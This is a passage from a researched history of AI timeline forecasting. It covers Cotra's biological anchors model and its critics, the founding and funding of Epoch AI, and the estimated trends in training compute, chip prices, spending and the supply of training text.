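|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | $16 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 1 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³² |
| 2040 | $64 billion | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2045 | $256 billion | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

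In 2025 the compute needed is about 13 million times the supply. By 2040 the need has fallen 1,000-fold, the most that Cotra allowed for this anchor. After that, only cheaper compute and higher spending can close the gap, which they do in 2045. This simple version keeps each rate of change constant until the quantity reaches its limit. Cotra reasoned that spending would double every two years at first and more slowly later, which would make the date a year or two earlier.

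The full model repeats the calculation for every possible compute requirement, not just the median of one anchor. For each year, it adds up the probabilities of the requirements that someone could afford to meet by then. The total is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It can't exceed 90%, because Cotra assumed that if TAI needs more compute than evolution used, it will not arrive this century. The total reaches 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

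### From one dispute to four

Cotra told Filan that writers such as Ray Kurzweil had already based AGI forecasts on the brain in the 1990s. They predicted that AGI would arrive when a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, at $1,000 or $10,000, say, and their dates fell between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought these forecasts had left out the large amount of computation needed for training. A computer that could run a mind is of little use without the right program, and training is the search for that program. In Cotra's experience, people either believed the earlier argument and expected AGI any day, or rejected it and expected to wait perhaps 70 years. Accounting for training made the decades in between look more likely.

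The date of transformative AI (TAI) affected which projects Open Philanthropy should fund. If there was a good chance of TAI within 10 to 20 years, it could support work on particular technologies and institutions that already existed. If TAI was at least 40 years away, slower projects such as working with high-school students would look better. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, had already put the chance of TAI by 2036 at 10% or more, and Cotra's results supported that.

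The model also let people find out why they disagreed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters predicted chip prices, the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of image classifiers. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model in place of Cotra's own:

| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
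| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute price halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute needed halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that the compute for TAI is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median year | 2050 | about 2090 |

The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, though they had only forecast progress on one narrow task. Most of the 40-year difference came from prices and especially spending, which a forecast of the date alone would not have shown.

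Yet the three trends do not account for the whole disagreement. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance that the compute for TAI is affordable by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave less than a 4% chance of TAI by 2070, even though the question required less economic growth than Cotra did. They must have doubted that the compute would be enough, or that Cotra's compute requirement was right. The tournament did not ask about the requirement.

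Others changed the inputs in the opposite direction. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, adjusted Cotra's code and got a median of 2036. To some extent, the model returns what its user already believed, since it can produce 2036 or 2090 depending on the inputs. But the user has to express that belief as something specific, such as a doubling time for spending, which a few years of data can contradict.

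That works for three of the four quantities, because people can collect records of prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. There will be no record of the fourth, the compute requirement, until somebody trains a transformative model.

In 2020 even the three measurable quantities had received little study. Cotra considered the hardware forecasts the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because the chip industry publishes detailed projections that Cotra had not read. Hadshar also quotes Cotra as saying, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Cotra started mainly from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months, then lengthened it to between 2 and 3.5 years because large groups of researchers had worked directly on image recognition, whereas nobody could yet test progress towards TAI in the same way. Cotra added that there was "massive room for judgment"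 in this adjustment, and that some readers would prefer to shorten the time.

The limit on algorithmic progress can matter more than the rate. In the worked example, restoring the 16-month halving time while keeping the 1,000-fold limit leaves the date at 2045, because algorithms reach the limit sooner. Removing the limit as well brings the date forward to 2039. The 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured is little evidence of where such gains might stop.

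### The revision of 2022

In August 2022 Cotra moved the median date for TAI from 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050, partly because of better information about hardware. According to Hadshar, the newest chips were two to three times as powerful as Cotra's reference chip, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's top speed rather than a third. Together these raised the forecast for 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. In the worked example, that alone would move the date from 2045 to 2041. Cotra had also become less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, which pushed the forecast later.

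But Cotra gave more weight to two changes in the requirement. The 2020 report had described a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 Cotra thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could speed up the rest. This also made short horizons more plausible, because a system that writes code and runs experiments might not need to learn entirely new skills as efficiently as people do. That need had been the main argument for long horizons.

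The Chinchilla result from earlier that year pushed the forecast slightly later. This puzzled some readers, because Chinchilla had shown how to get better performance from the same compute. The forecast moved later because Cotra had fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain, and Chinchilla implied that a model of a given size should train on more text than developers had thought. That raised the estimated training compute. If Cotra had fixed a level of performance instead, the same result would have made the forecast earlier.

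The revision therefore only partly supports the case for measurement. Cotra could correct the hardware figures by checking prices and specifications, but no dataset could have supplied the larger changes, which came from reconsidering what TAI would have to do.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The essay begins with an imaginary conversation with Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹³ operations per second, based on the retina, the part whose computations scientists understood best. He then extended the trend in computing power and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by then.

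The hardware forecast was very accurate, and supercomputers passed the mark in 2008. In the dialogue, Moravec says that two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift the date by only about seven years. The predicted date for human-level AI had passed 11 years before Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue.

Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on three things: the available computing power, how fast knowledge of algorithms and cognition grows, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Ignorance of any one is enough to ruin the prediction. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but the second is much harder to quantify, and Yudkowsky wrote that "we know almost nothing" about the third.

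The same point applies to Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if this were exactly true, no one could work out the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum.

Yudkowsky also denied that the brain is a good guide to the third factor. Most neurons fire well under 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many computations in parallel that a chip could do quickly one after another. Yudkowsky estimated that the brain also uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation. A designer who understood intelligence well enough could therefore build a mind that needs less computation than a brain.

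Cotra's model includes all three factors and corrects Moravec's most obvious omission, the compute needed for training, so it won't necessarily fail as his forecast did. But his failure shows that a forecaster can get the measurable factor right and still miss the date badly by leaving something out, and nobody can be sure that Cotra's list is complete.

Ignorance of any one factor ruins a prediction of a single year, but it does not necessarily ruin a probability distribution. In the worked example, the gap between supply and need shrinks tenfold about every two and a half years while all three trends continue, so a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about two and a half years. Cotra told Filan that the requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude, which at that rate spreads the date over more than 50 years. A range that wide already reflects the ignorance Yudkowsky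 describes. His objection still holds in part, because better data on chips and spending cannot narrow the range much when most of its width comes from the third factor.

### Karnofsky's reply

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky argued that most of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how developers would build TAI. He also thought Yudkowsky had misread how the compute estimates related to an overall judgment about dates. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* concedes most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised, but defends the method as a way of setting bounds.

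Epoch AI's summary gives a reason to treat the resulting date as a soft upper limit. Training one enormous model with the methods of 2020 is an unusually crude way to build TAI, so if it would work at some affordable scale, a cleverer method could only make TAI arrive sooner. The limit is soft because a lack of data or a government ban could still cause delays.

Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with 2050 as a soft upper limit. He expected researchers to find better methods long before the 2050s, and Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030.

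But the date of the limit depends on the anchor. The evolution anchor is the most cautious of the six, and the argument that its amount of compute would be enough needs the fewest assumptions about how efficiently machines can learn. According to *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, this anchor does not reach a 50% chance until about 2090. Bringing the limit forward to 2050 requires Cotra's guesses about horizons and weights, which Yudkowsky distrusted most. Without those guesses, the argument supports a limit near the end of the century, and only if compute keeps getting cheaper until then.

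### Is it only Moore's law?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist focused on that last condition. As Astral Codex Ten recounts the argument, Cotra's model essentially just assumes that Moore's law will continue indefinitely. If it does, there will eventually be enough compute for anything, even for repeating hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so the biological detail adds little.

Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that Cotra's model is still useful for calculating a date from them. The comparison with a meteor is too generous, because the model's dates depend heavily on compute getting cheaper. In the worked example, falling prices multiply the available compute by 256 between 2025 and 2045. If the price stayed at its 2025 level, spending 1% of American GDP in 2100, or about $2.2 trillion, would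 buy 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is about a thirtieth of the medium-horizon median, even after algorithms had improved as much as Cotra allowed. The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, would then give no date this century.

So nostalgebraist was right that the forecast depends heavily on falling prices, but the model does more than restate them. Higher spending contributes another factor of 256 over the same 20 years, and better algorithms cut the compute required to a thousandth of its 2020 level. Predicting a date also requires an estimate of how much compute is enough, which the anchors are meant to provide.

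Nostalgebraist also argued, as a secondary point, that the forecast for algorithmic progress rested mostly on one paper about image classifiers. Later measurements found much faster progress than Cotra had assumed.

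## The training-compute database and the founding of Epoch, 2021 and 2022

In 2020 the public record of training compute still consisted mainly of OpenAI's 15 systems. In Filan's interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla recalls that as a doctoral student he found this strange, given how much interest AI was attracting. He and a colleague, Pablo Villalobos, began listing about a hundred important machine-learning papers, with the size of each model and the resources its developers had used. That list grew into Epoch AI and its public database, which Epoch AI says covered more than 3,200 systems by 2026.

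### Two ways to estimate training compute

The team estimated training compute by the same two methods as OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains both methods in detail.

The first method counts operations. In a language model, each parameter takes part in one multiply-and-add step per token. As with AlexNet, that makes two operations, which training triples, for a total of six FLOP per parameter per token:

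training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, report that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and that they trained it on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

OpenAI's published total is 3.14 × 10²³, probably from much the same calculation.

The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter once per token. Many image-recognition networks apply the same parameters to one part of an image after another, so the formula underestimates their training compute. It overestimates compute for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only a few parts of the network for each token. Google's Switch Transformer has 1.5 trillion parameters, nearly nine times as many as GPT-3, but Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) report in *Carbon Emissions and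 Large Neural Network Training* that its training took only about a quarter as much compute as GPT-3's. For such models, anyone estimating compute has to count only the parameters active for each token, and not every developer publishes that number.

The second method works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

*Utilization* is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

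OpenAI told Patterson and colleagues that each of GPT-3's chips ran at 24.6 trillion FLOP/s, about 20% of the peak speed of 125 trillion. Patterson and colleagues took the number of chips, 10,000, from an Nvidia press release and used OpenAI's published total to calculate that training would have taken 14.8 days at that speed. Because the number of days was derived from the total, it can't confirm the first estimate, but the example does show how much the second method depends on utilization. An outsider who knew the number of chips and days but not the achieved speed would have estimated 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 50% too high, using the 30% utilization that Epoch recommends for large language models. With 10%, which the team often assumed for the systems in its first dataset, the estimate would have been 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the true figure.

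The outsider would also have needed to know which number format the developers used, because the typical peak speed of chips in common use in 2018 was about 12 times higher with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. Papers often leave this out. Some also leave out the type of chip, and for those the team used an average for the year.

For these reasons Epoch prefers to count operations when it can. For a few models, the team had enough information to use both methods, and the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. As with OpenAI's estimates, errors of that size matter little for a long trend.

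The database includes only each model's final training run, because developers seldom report their failed runs and preliminary experiments. It also dates each model by its public release, since outsiders rarely know when training began. Sevilla told Filan that the models companies were testing internally might be two to four times as large as those they had released.

### Two eras or three?

The first major result came out in February 2022. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems from 1952 onwards. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, such as having more than 1,000 citations. Systems from 2020 or later had not had time to gather citations, so the team used its own judgment for those.

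| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, excluding the largest systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022, largest systems only | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

Sevilla and colleagues called these the Pre Deep Learning Era, the Deep Learning Era and the Large-Scale Era. They summarised the doubling times as roughly 20, 6 and 10 months respectively.

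The data support the first break well. The two intervals are far apart, OpenAI had found a similar change, and starting the second era in 2010 or in 2012, the year of AlexNet, makes almost no difference. The data do not show how sudden the change was. Only 19 systems cover the first 58 years, and there is no visible jump around 2010, so growth may have sped up gradually.

The third era is much less certain. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale systems by eye, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in late 2015. They then looked for a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice, and settled on 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems of about the same date. They averaged the logarithm of compute so that one huge system would not dominate. They named 13 systems that could reasonably have gone in either group.

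Lowering the threshold raised the number of systems classed as large-scale from 20 to 32, but their doubling time only rose from 10.3 to 11.6 months. This shows that the growth rate is fairly robust, but it is weak evidence that large-scale systems are a separate kind of system, because a threshold will divide any scattered set of points into a higher and a lower group.

The two growth rates also make the Large-Scale Era look more like a sudden jump, after which the rest of the field began to catch up, than a lasting second trend. On the trend lines for 2016 to 2022, the large-scale systems began with about 1,300 times as much compute as ordinary systems and ended with only 30 times as much. If both lines had continued, ordinary systems would have caught up about five years later.

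Sevilla and colleagues argued for a separate category mainly because companies had begun to spend far more on single projects than the earlier trend would have suggested. They cited rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020, though Carey had estimated only $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. Even if Sevilla's figures are right, they fall over time, which again fits a jump better than a new trend.

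Much of the apparent slowdown among the largest systems comes from two of DeepMind's Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues also separately examined the systems that set a new record for compute. The compute used by these systems doubled every 7.2 months between 2009 and 2016 and, leaving out the two Go programs, every 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022. Each period has only seven to nine systems, so the margins of error are wide.

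Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they were not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular systems. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary for general readers, calls the three eras one of the paper's "more speculative" contributions.

Two years later Epoch largely dropped the third era. Its *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) used 333 estimates for the years since 2010, up from 98. It replaced the old threshold with a simpler rule that counts a system as a *frontier model* if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Without the two Go programs, frontier compute grew quickly until about 2018 and then by a factor of 4.2 a year, doubling about every six months. Compute for all notable systems grew by a factor of 4.1 a year over the whole period, and the separate ten-month trend no longer appeared.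 The size of the slowdown is still uncertain, since including the two Go programs lowers recent growth to a factor of 3.3 a year.

### Why 3.4 months became 5.7

OpenAI had found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Sevilla and colleagues got 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. They had more systems and a longer period, and to find out which mattered they divided their data at the end of 2017, where OpenAI's had stopped:

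| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Trend line at start and end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 10¹⁶ to 10²¹ |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 5 × 10¹⁹ to 10²³ |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 8 × 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10²² |

Over the period OpenAI had studied, including twice as many systems raised the estimated doubling time only from 3.4 to 3.7 months, so nearly all of the correction came from the four extra years of data.

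Compute can grow faster in each half than over the whole period because the second line starts below the end of the first. The last column shows the first line ending at 10²¹ FLOP and the second starting 20 times lower. OpenAI's period ended just after DeepMind had trained its Go programs, which used so much compute that they pulled up the end of the first line. Most notable systems in the next few years used much less. A line through the whole period has to allow for that drop, so it is less steep than the line for either half.

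Another analyst, Alex Lyzhov, had compared the largest system of 2017 with the largest of 2020 and concluded that compute was taking more than two years to double. The Go programs came at the end of OpenAI's period and at the start of Lyzhov's, so they made growth look very fast in OpenAI's analysis and very slow in Lyzhov's.

Sevilla and colleagues suggested that either a single trend had slowed after 2017 or OpenAI had mixed large-scale and regular systems that should be kept apart. They preferred the second explanation, but it leaves an oddity, because the training compute of regular systems doubled every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months afterwards, yet only every 5.7 months over the whole period. It is safest to treat 5.7 months as a good long-run average and rates for periods of four or five years as unreliable.

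The correction greatly changes forecasts. Over three years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 1,500, while doubling every 5.7 months multiplies it by about 80. Carey had used the faster rate to estimate that a private company could keep up with the trend for only 3.5 to 4.5 years. With the slower rate and Carey's other assumptions, a company could keep up for six to nine years.

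GPT-3 and GPT-4 allow a rough test of the two rates. Extrapolating from GPT-3's release in May 2020 to GPT-4's in March 2023 gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the corrected rate and about 3 × 10²⁶ at OpenAI's. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵, but this is uncertain because OpenAI did not publish the details. The close match also depends partly on starting from GPT-3. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero had already used at least half as much compute as GPT-3, and extrapolating from it at the corrected rate would overshoot GPT-4 more than twentyfold.

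In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still gave an average doubling time of about six months for the training compute of notable systems since 2010.

### The founding of Epoch

The paper's six authors and a software engineer, Edu Roldán, launched Epoch in the spring of 2022. Its website now gives 2021 as the founding year, presumably counting from the start of the database. Epoch operated under the legal and financial umbrella of its fiscal sponsor, the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

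Epoch's first large grant came from Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked. Open Philanthropy gave $1.96 million in June 2022 as part of its programme on potential risks from advanced AI (*Epoch — General Support (2022)*). It had already funded Sevilla's work on the three-eras paper, and one of its researchers, Tom Davidson, advised the new institute.

In its launch statement, Epoch AI said it wanted to clarify "when and how transformative AI capabilities will be developed". It planned to collect data on machine learning, explain the trends and extrapolate them. It also planned to build quantitative models of when advanced AI might arrive. Epoch would use numbers from the trends in these models, and use the models to identify which trends were most worth measuring.

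The forecasts of prices and algorithms in Cotra's report were thinly researched, which showed why someone might want better data on both. One of Epoch's first publications was a guide to biological anchors, and Marius Hobbhahn, one of its founders, reworked Cotra's model. So measurement was at first partly a way to improve forecasts of when AGI would arrive.

### How far the emphasis changed

Three years later, Sevilla described the institute differently in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), which gives its mission as improving society's understanding of "the trajectory of AI". Sevilla wrote that Epoch had begun as an effort to organise data on AI models, and listed its main activities as collecting data, developing benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), evaluating models and advising clients. The account does not mention transformative AI or list modelling its arrival among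 the activities.

Epoch's other work shows that it had not dropped the question of when, though the two statements alone suggest it had. In 2024 Sevilla told Filan that a key question at Epoch was when AI would reach different levels of automation, and how quickly the change would happen. In March 2025, three months before Sevilla's account, nine researchers published GATE, a model of how AI automation might affect the economy. Sevilla later wrote a forecast of AI progress to 2040 with Yafah Edelman, which appears in Epoch AI's list of his publications, *Jaime Sevilla*. By 2026 the institute said that it "tracks and forecasts" AI.

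The database had also come before the institute, so Sevilla's version of how Epoch began is fair. The purpose of the data later changed. In 2022 the launch statement presented trends and models as two halves of one research programme on transformative AI. By 2025 the data had become a service in its own right, useful to people with no interest in when transformative AI would arrive. Epoch also added databases of chips and large computing clusters, and later of data centres, AI companies and chip sales.

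One likely reason is that better data could fill only some of the gaps in the models. The amount of compute TAI would need was still a guess. When Filan asked in 2024, Sevilla suggested a range from 10²⁶ to 10³⁶ FLOP, with every order of magnitude about equally likely, and warned against taking such numbers very seriously. At the corrected rate, compute would take about 16 years to grow by those ten orders of magnitude, and much longer if growth slowed, as Sevilla expected it to.

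The same data can be immediately useful to governments. Sevilla argued that most information about AI would otherwise stay with a few people close to the technology, and told Filan that decisions should rest on "facts rather than vibes". The best example was an American executive order that placed extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anyone choosing such a threshold needs to know how much compute existing models have used and how soon new models will exceed the threshold. Sevilla suspected that officials had consulted Epoch's data for the order, but did not know whether they had.

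Collecting data also suited an organisation whose members disagreed about AI. Hobbhahn left to found Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Another founder, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three other employees to start Mechanize, a company that aims to help AI automate work. People with different aims can work together on a compute database more easily than they can agree on an official forecast or a policy position. Epoch takes no position on whether AI progress is good.

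Sevilla contrasted this approach with that of AI Impacts, which relied more on surveys and analogies with other technologies. But the range Sevilla gave in the same interview for the compute TAI would need was a personal judgment, much like a survey answer.

Paying clients are a third possible reason. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the British government, the EU's AI Office and the investment firm Bridgewater, among others. Where the list describes the work, it is mostly benchmarks, model evaluations and reports on costs or energy use, and none of it is described as a forecast of when TAI will arrive. Sevilla says these contracts help pay for Epoch's public work and draw its attention to urgent questions. They therefore probably pushed Epoch towards practical measurement.

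The database came before Epoch's clients, so they cannot explain why it was built, and they do not provide most of Epoch's money. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had awarded Epoch about $48 million by October 2026. It wanted more than data, and in 2023 it gave Epoch a separate grant of $188,558 for "worldview investigations", its term for research on big questions such as when transformative AI might arrive.

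Clients seem to have had more influence on the benchmarks. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics, and was the only AI company with access to it when Sevilla wrote in 2025. Epoch had told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. Sevilla called this a mistake and acknowledged that OpenAI's special access had reduced confidence in its models' scores. He promised to disclose funders and give companies equal access in future. Client influence is less of a concern for the compute database, because anyone can download it and check how the team made each estimate.

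## Counting chips, spending and text, 2022 to 2026

A developer can use more training compute by getting more computation per dollar, spending more, or running the chips for longer. Each of these has its own limit, so extrapolating the compute trend requires knowing how much each contributes. When Cotra wrote in 2020, researchers' estimates of how long it took for computation per dollar to increase tenfold ranged from about six to 15 years.

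### Cheaper hardware

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu at Epoch AI estimated how fast speed per dollar had grown for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most large models. They merged two existing lists into one of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and divided each chip's peak speed by its price. Speed per dollar had doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), close to the 2.5 years Cotra had assumed.

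The rate depended somewhat on the choice of chips. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years among 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used, and every 2.95 years among the GPUs that offered the best value in each month. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that researchers had switched to better chips over time, which would make their GPUs seem to improve faster than GPUs in general, so they kept their estimate of about 2.5 years. They published their code but could not publish the data, so this estimate is harder to check than the training-compute database.

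Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described a much faster trend, in which GPUs become 25 times faster every five years. Part of the disagreement is about number formats, since chips run faster with shorter numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) points out that "Huang's law" mixes speeds for formats from 16 bits down to 4. The resulting rate of progress is nearly double the paper's own estimate, and that rate cannot continue for long because there are few bits left to remove.

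Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. That is a doubling time of 1.7 years, shorter than Cotra assumed and much shorter than the 4.1 years that superforecasters expected in 2022. Epoch's measure differs from theirs, though, because it tracks what the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter, so chips that sold badly hardly count. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most of the spending. Because the growth rate depends so heavily on one new generation of chips, it is a weak guide to the next few years.

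### More spending and longer runs

The cost of a training run is harder to observe than the price of a chip. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates it by multiplying the total hours that the chips ran by an hourly share of each chip's purchase price, then adding 23% for the network that connects them. A simpler method, based on cloud rental prices for the chips, gives costs about twice as high but a similar growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 3.2. The growth rate is therefore better established than the cost of any particular run.

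Epoch now puts that growth higher, at 3.5-fold a year. Combined with the 49% gain in performance per dollar, this implies that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to Epoch's direct estimate of 5-fold for the largest language models since 2020. The match is partly luck, since the figures cover different years, but it suggests that spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale and cheaper hardware for the rest.

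Longer training runs are hidden inside the spending, because using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. To separate them, Epoch AI fitted a trend to each physical component for the largest models since 2018:

| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
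| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

Together, these three trends give 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch found in the same models' training compute. Each trend is based on a different set of models because different models have different details missing. Better utilization may add another 10% a year, but Epoch had utilization figures for only 22 models.

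Of the three, training length will probably reach its limit first. Developers have little reason to continue a run for more than a year when they could start again with better algorithms. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, for 72 days. If runs keep getting 53% longer each year, they will last a year by 2028.

After that, only more and faster chips could keep compute growing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that these have together raised the computing power used in frontier runs 2.4-fold a year. The world's stock of Nvidia computing power has grown at almost the same rate, 2.3-fold a year, so the largest runs could grow faster only by taking a bigger share of it. Over five years, growth of 4.2-fold a year multiplies compute by about 1,300, compared with about 80 for growth of 2.4-fold a year.

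### How much text there is

Larger models also need more text, and people have written a limited amount. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues estimated the *data stock*, the total amount of usable training text, and compared it with the growth of training datasets.

They had no independent test of quality, so they looked at what developers already used: books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia, and web pages that had passed some filter, such as Reddit votes. They counted the text in digitised books, scientific papers and public computer code, and assumed these would make up 30% to 50% of a good dataset. That gave an estimated stock of about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

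The largest dataset in October 2022 had 2 trillion words, and dataset sizes were doubling every 16 months, while the stock of high-quality text was growing by only 4% or 5% a year. On these central estimates, the largest dataset would overtake the stock near the end of 2025. The full model, which allowed for uncertainty in each input and also projected dataset sizes from the compute developers could afford, gave a somewhat earlier date, probably before 2026 and almost certainly before 2027. Lower-quality text, such as ordinary social-media posts, would run out between 2030 and 2050.

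In 2024 the team published a new version with a very different answer:

| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as usable | Curated text and about as much filtered web text | Public web text of sufficient quality, used more than once |
| Central estimate of the stock | 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens | 300 trillion tokens |
| Range | 6 to 21 trillion tokens | 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens |
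| Central date of exhaustion | 2024 | 2028 |
| Range of dates | 2023 to 2027 | 2026 to 2032 |

Epoch AI attributes the change to two results from other researchers, which changed what text counted as usable rather than the count of the world's text. One team found that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Another found that a model could train on the same text several times with little harm, which raised it another two to five times. Together these results account for most of the increase, since 11 trillion tokens multiplied by 10 to 25 is about 110 to 280 trillion.

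The 2022 forecast was right about the growth of datasets. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so a dataset passed the central estimate of the stock of text in the year Epoch now gives for the forecast. But developers had not run out of text, because the stock was much larger than estimated. Most of the error came from a judgment about quality that Villalobos and colleagues had already marked as doubtful, by listing better filtering of low-quality text among the things that could prove them wrong. In a summary of the work, Epoch AI had also called the forecast's assumptions of unchanged trends and no major gains in data efficiency "unrealistic".

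A stock nearly 30 times larger delayed the central date by only four years, because datasets were growing so fast. This makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in the stock, but it remains sensitive to how developers train. If they follow the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of C FLOP needs

D = √(20C / 6)

tokens. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then need about 400 trillion, roughly the whole stock. Many developers instead *overtrain*, which means using a smaller model and more text than the ratio recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the text would run out in 2027, and with 100 times as many, in 2025.

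By late 2026 nobody outside the leading companies could check these dates directly, because the companies do not publish the size of their datasets. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of that compute had been used on text at the Chinchilla ratio, the run would have needed about 40 trillion tokens, a seventh of the stock. With 100-fold overtraining it would have needed 400 trillion, more than the central estimate of the stock. Such heavy overtraining is more common in small models, so the stock is unlikely to have run out by 2025, but most of the forecast's range is still possible.

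Epoch AI has not settled whether a shortage of data would limit scaling. In January 2026, it listed a study of the question among its projects that still needed a funder (Epoch AI, 2026). The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that natural text will run out between about 2027 and 2029.

Developers can also train on *synthetic data*, which is text written by AI models. There is no shortage of it, since OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Its quality is harder to ensure, because models that train repeatedly on their own output can become more uniform and less realistic. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. About 40% of the training data for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model from 2024, was synthetic, but that was only some 400 billion tokens, far less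 than the largest models use.

Epoch AI made a speculative estimate of how much compute it would take to replace natural text altogether. If an existing model reasoned step by step to write better training text for a larger one, producing the text might take about as much compute as the training itself. Developers could then make up for a shortage of text by using more compute. Counts of text can be used to predict roughly when datasets will reach a given size, but whether progress slows at that point depends on methods that the counts leave out.

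### Can scaling continue to 2030?

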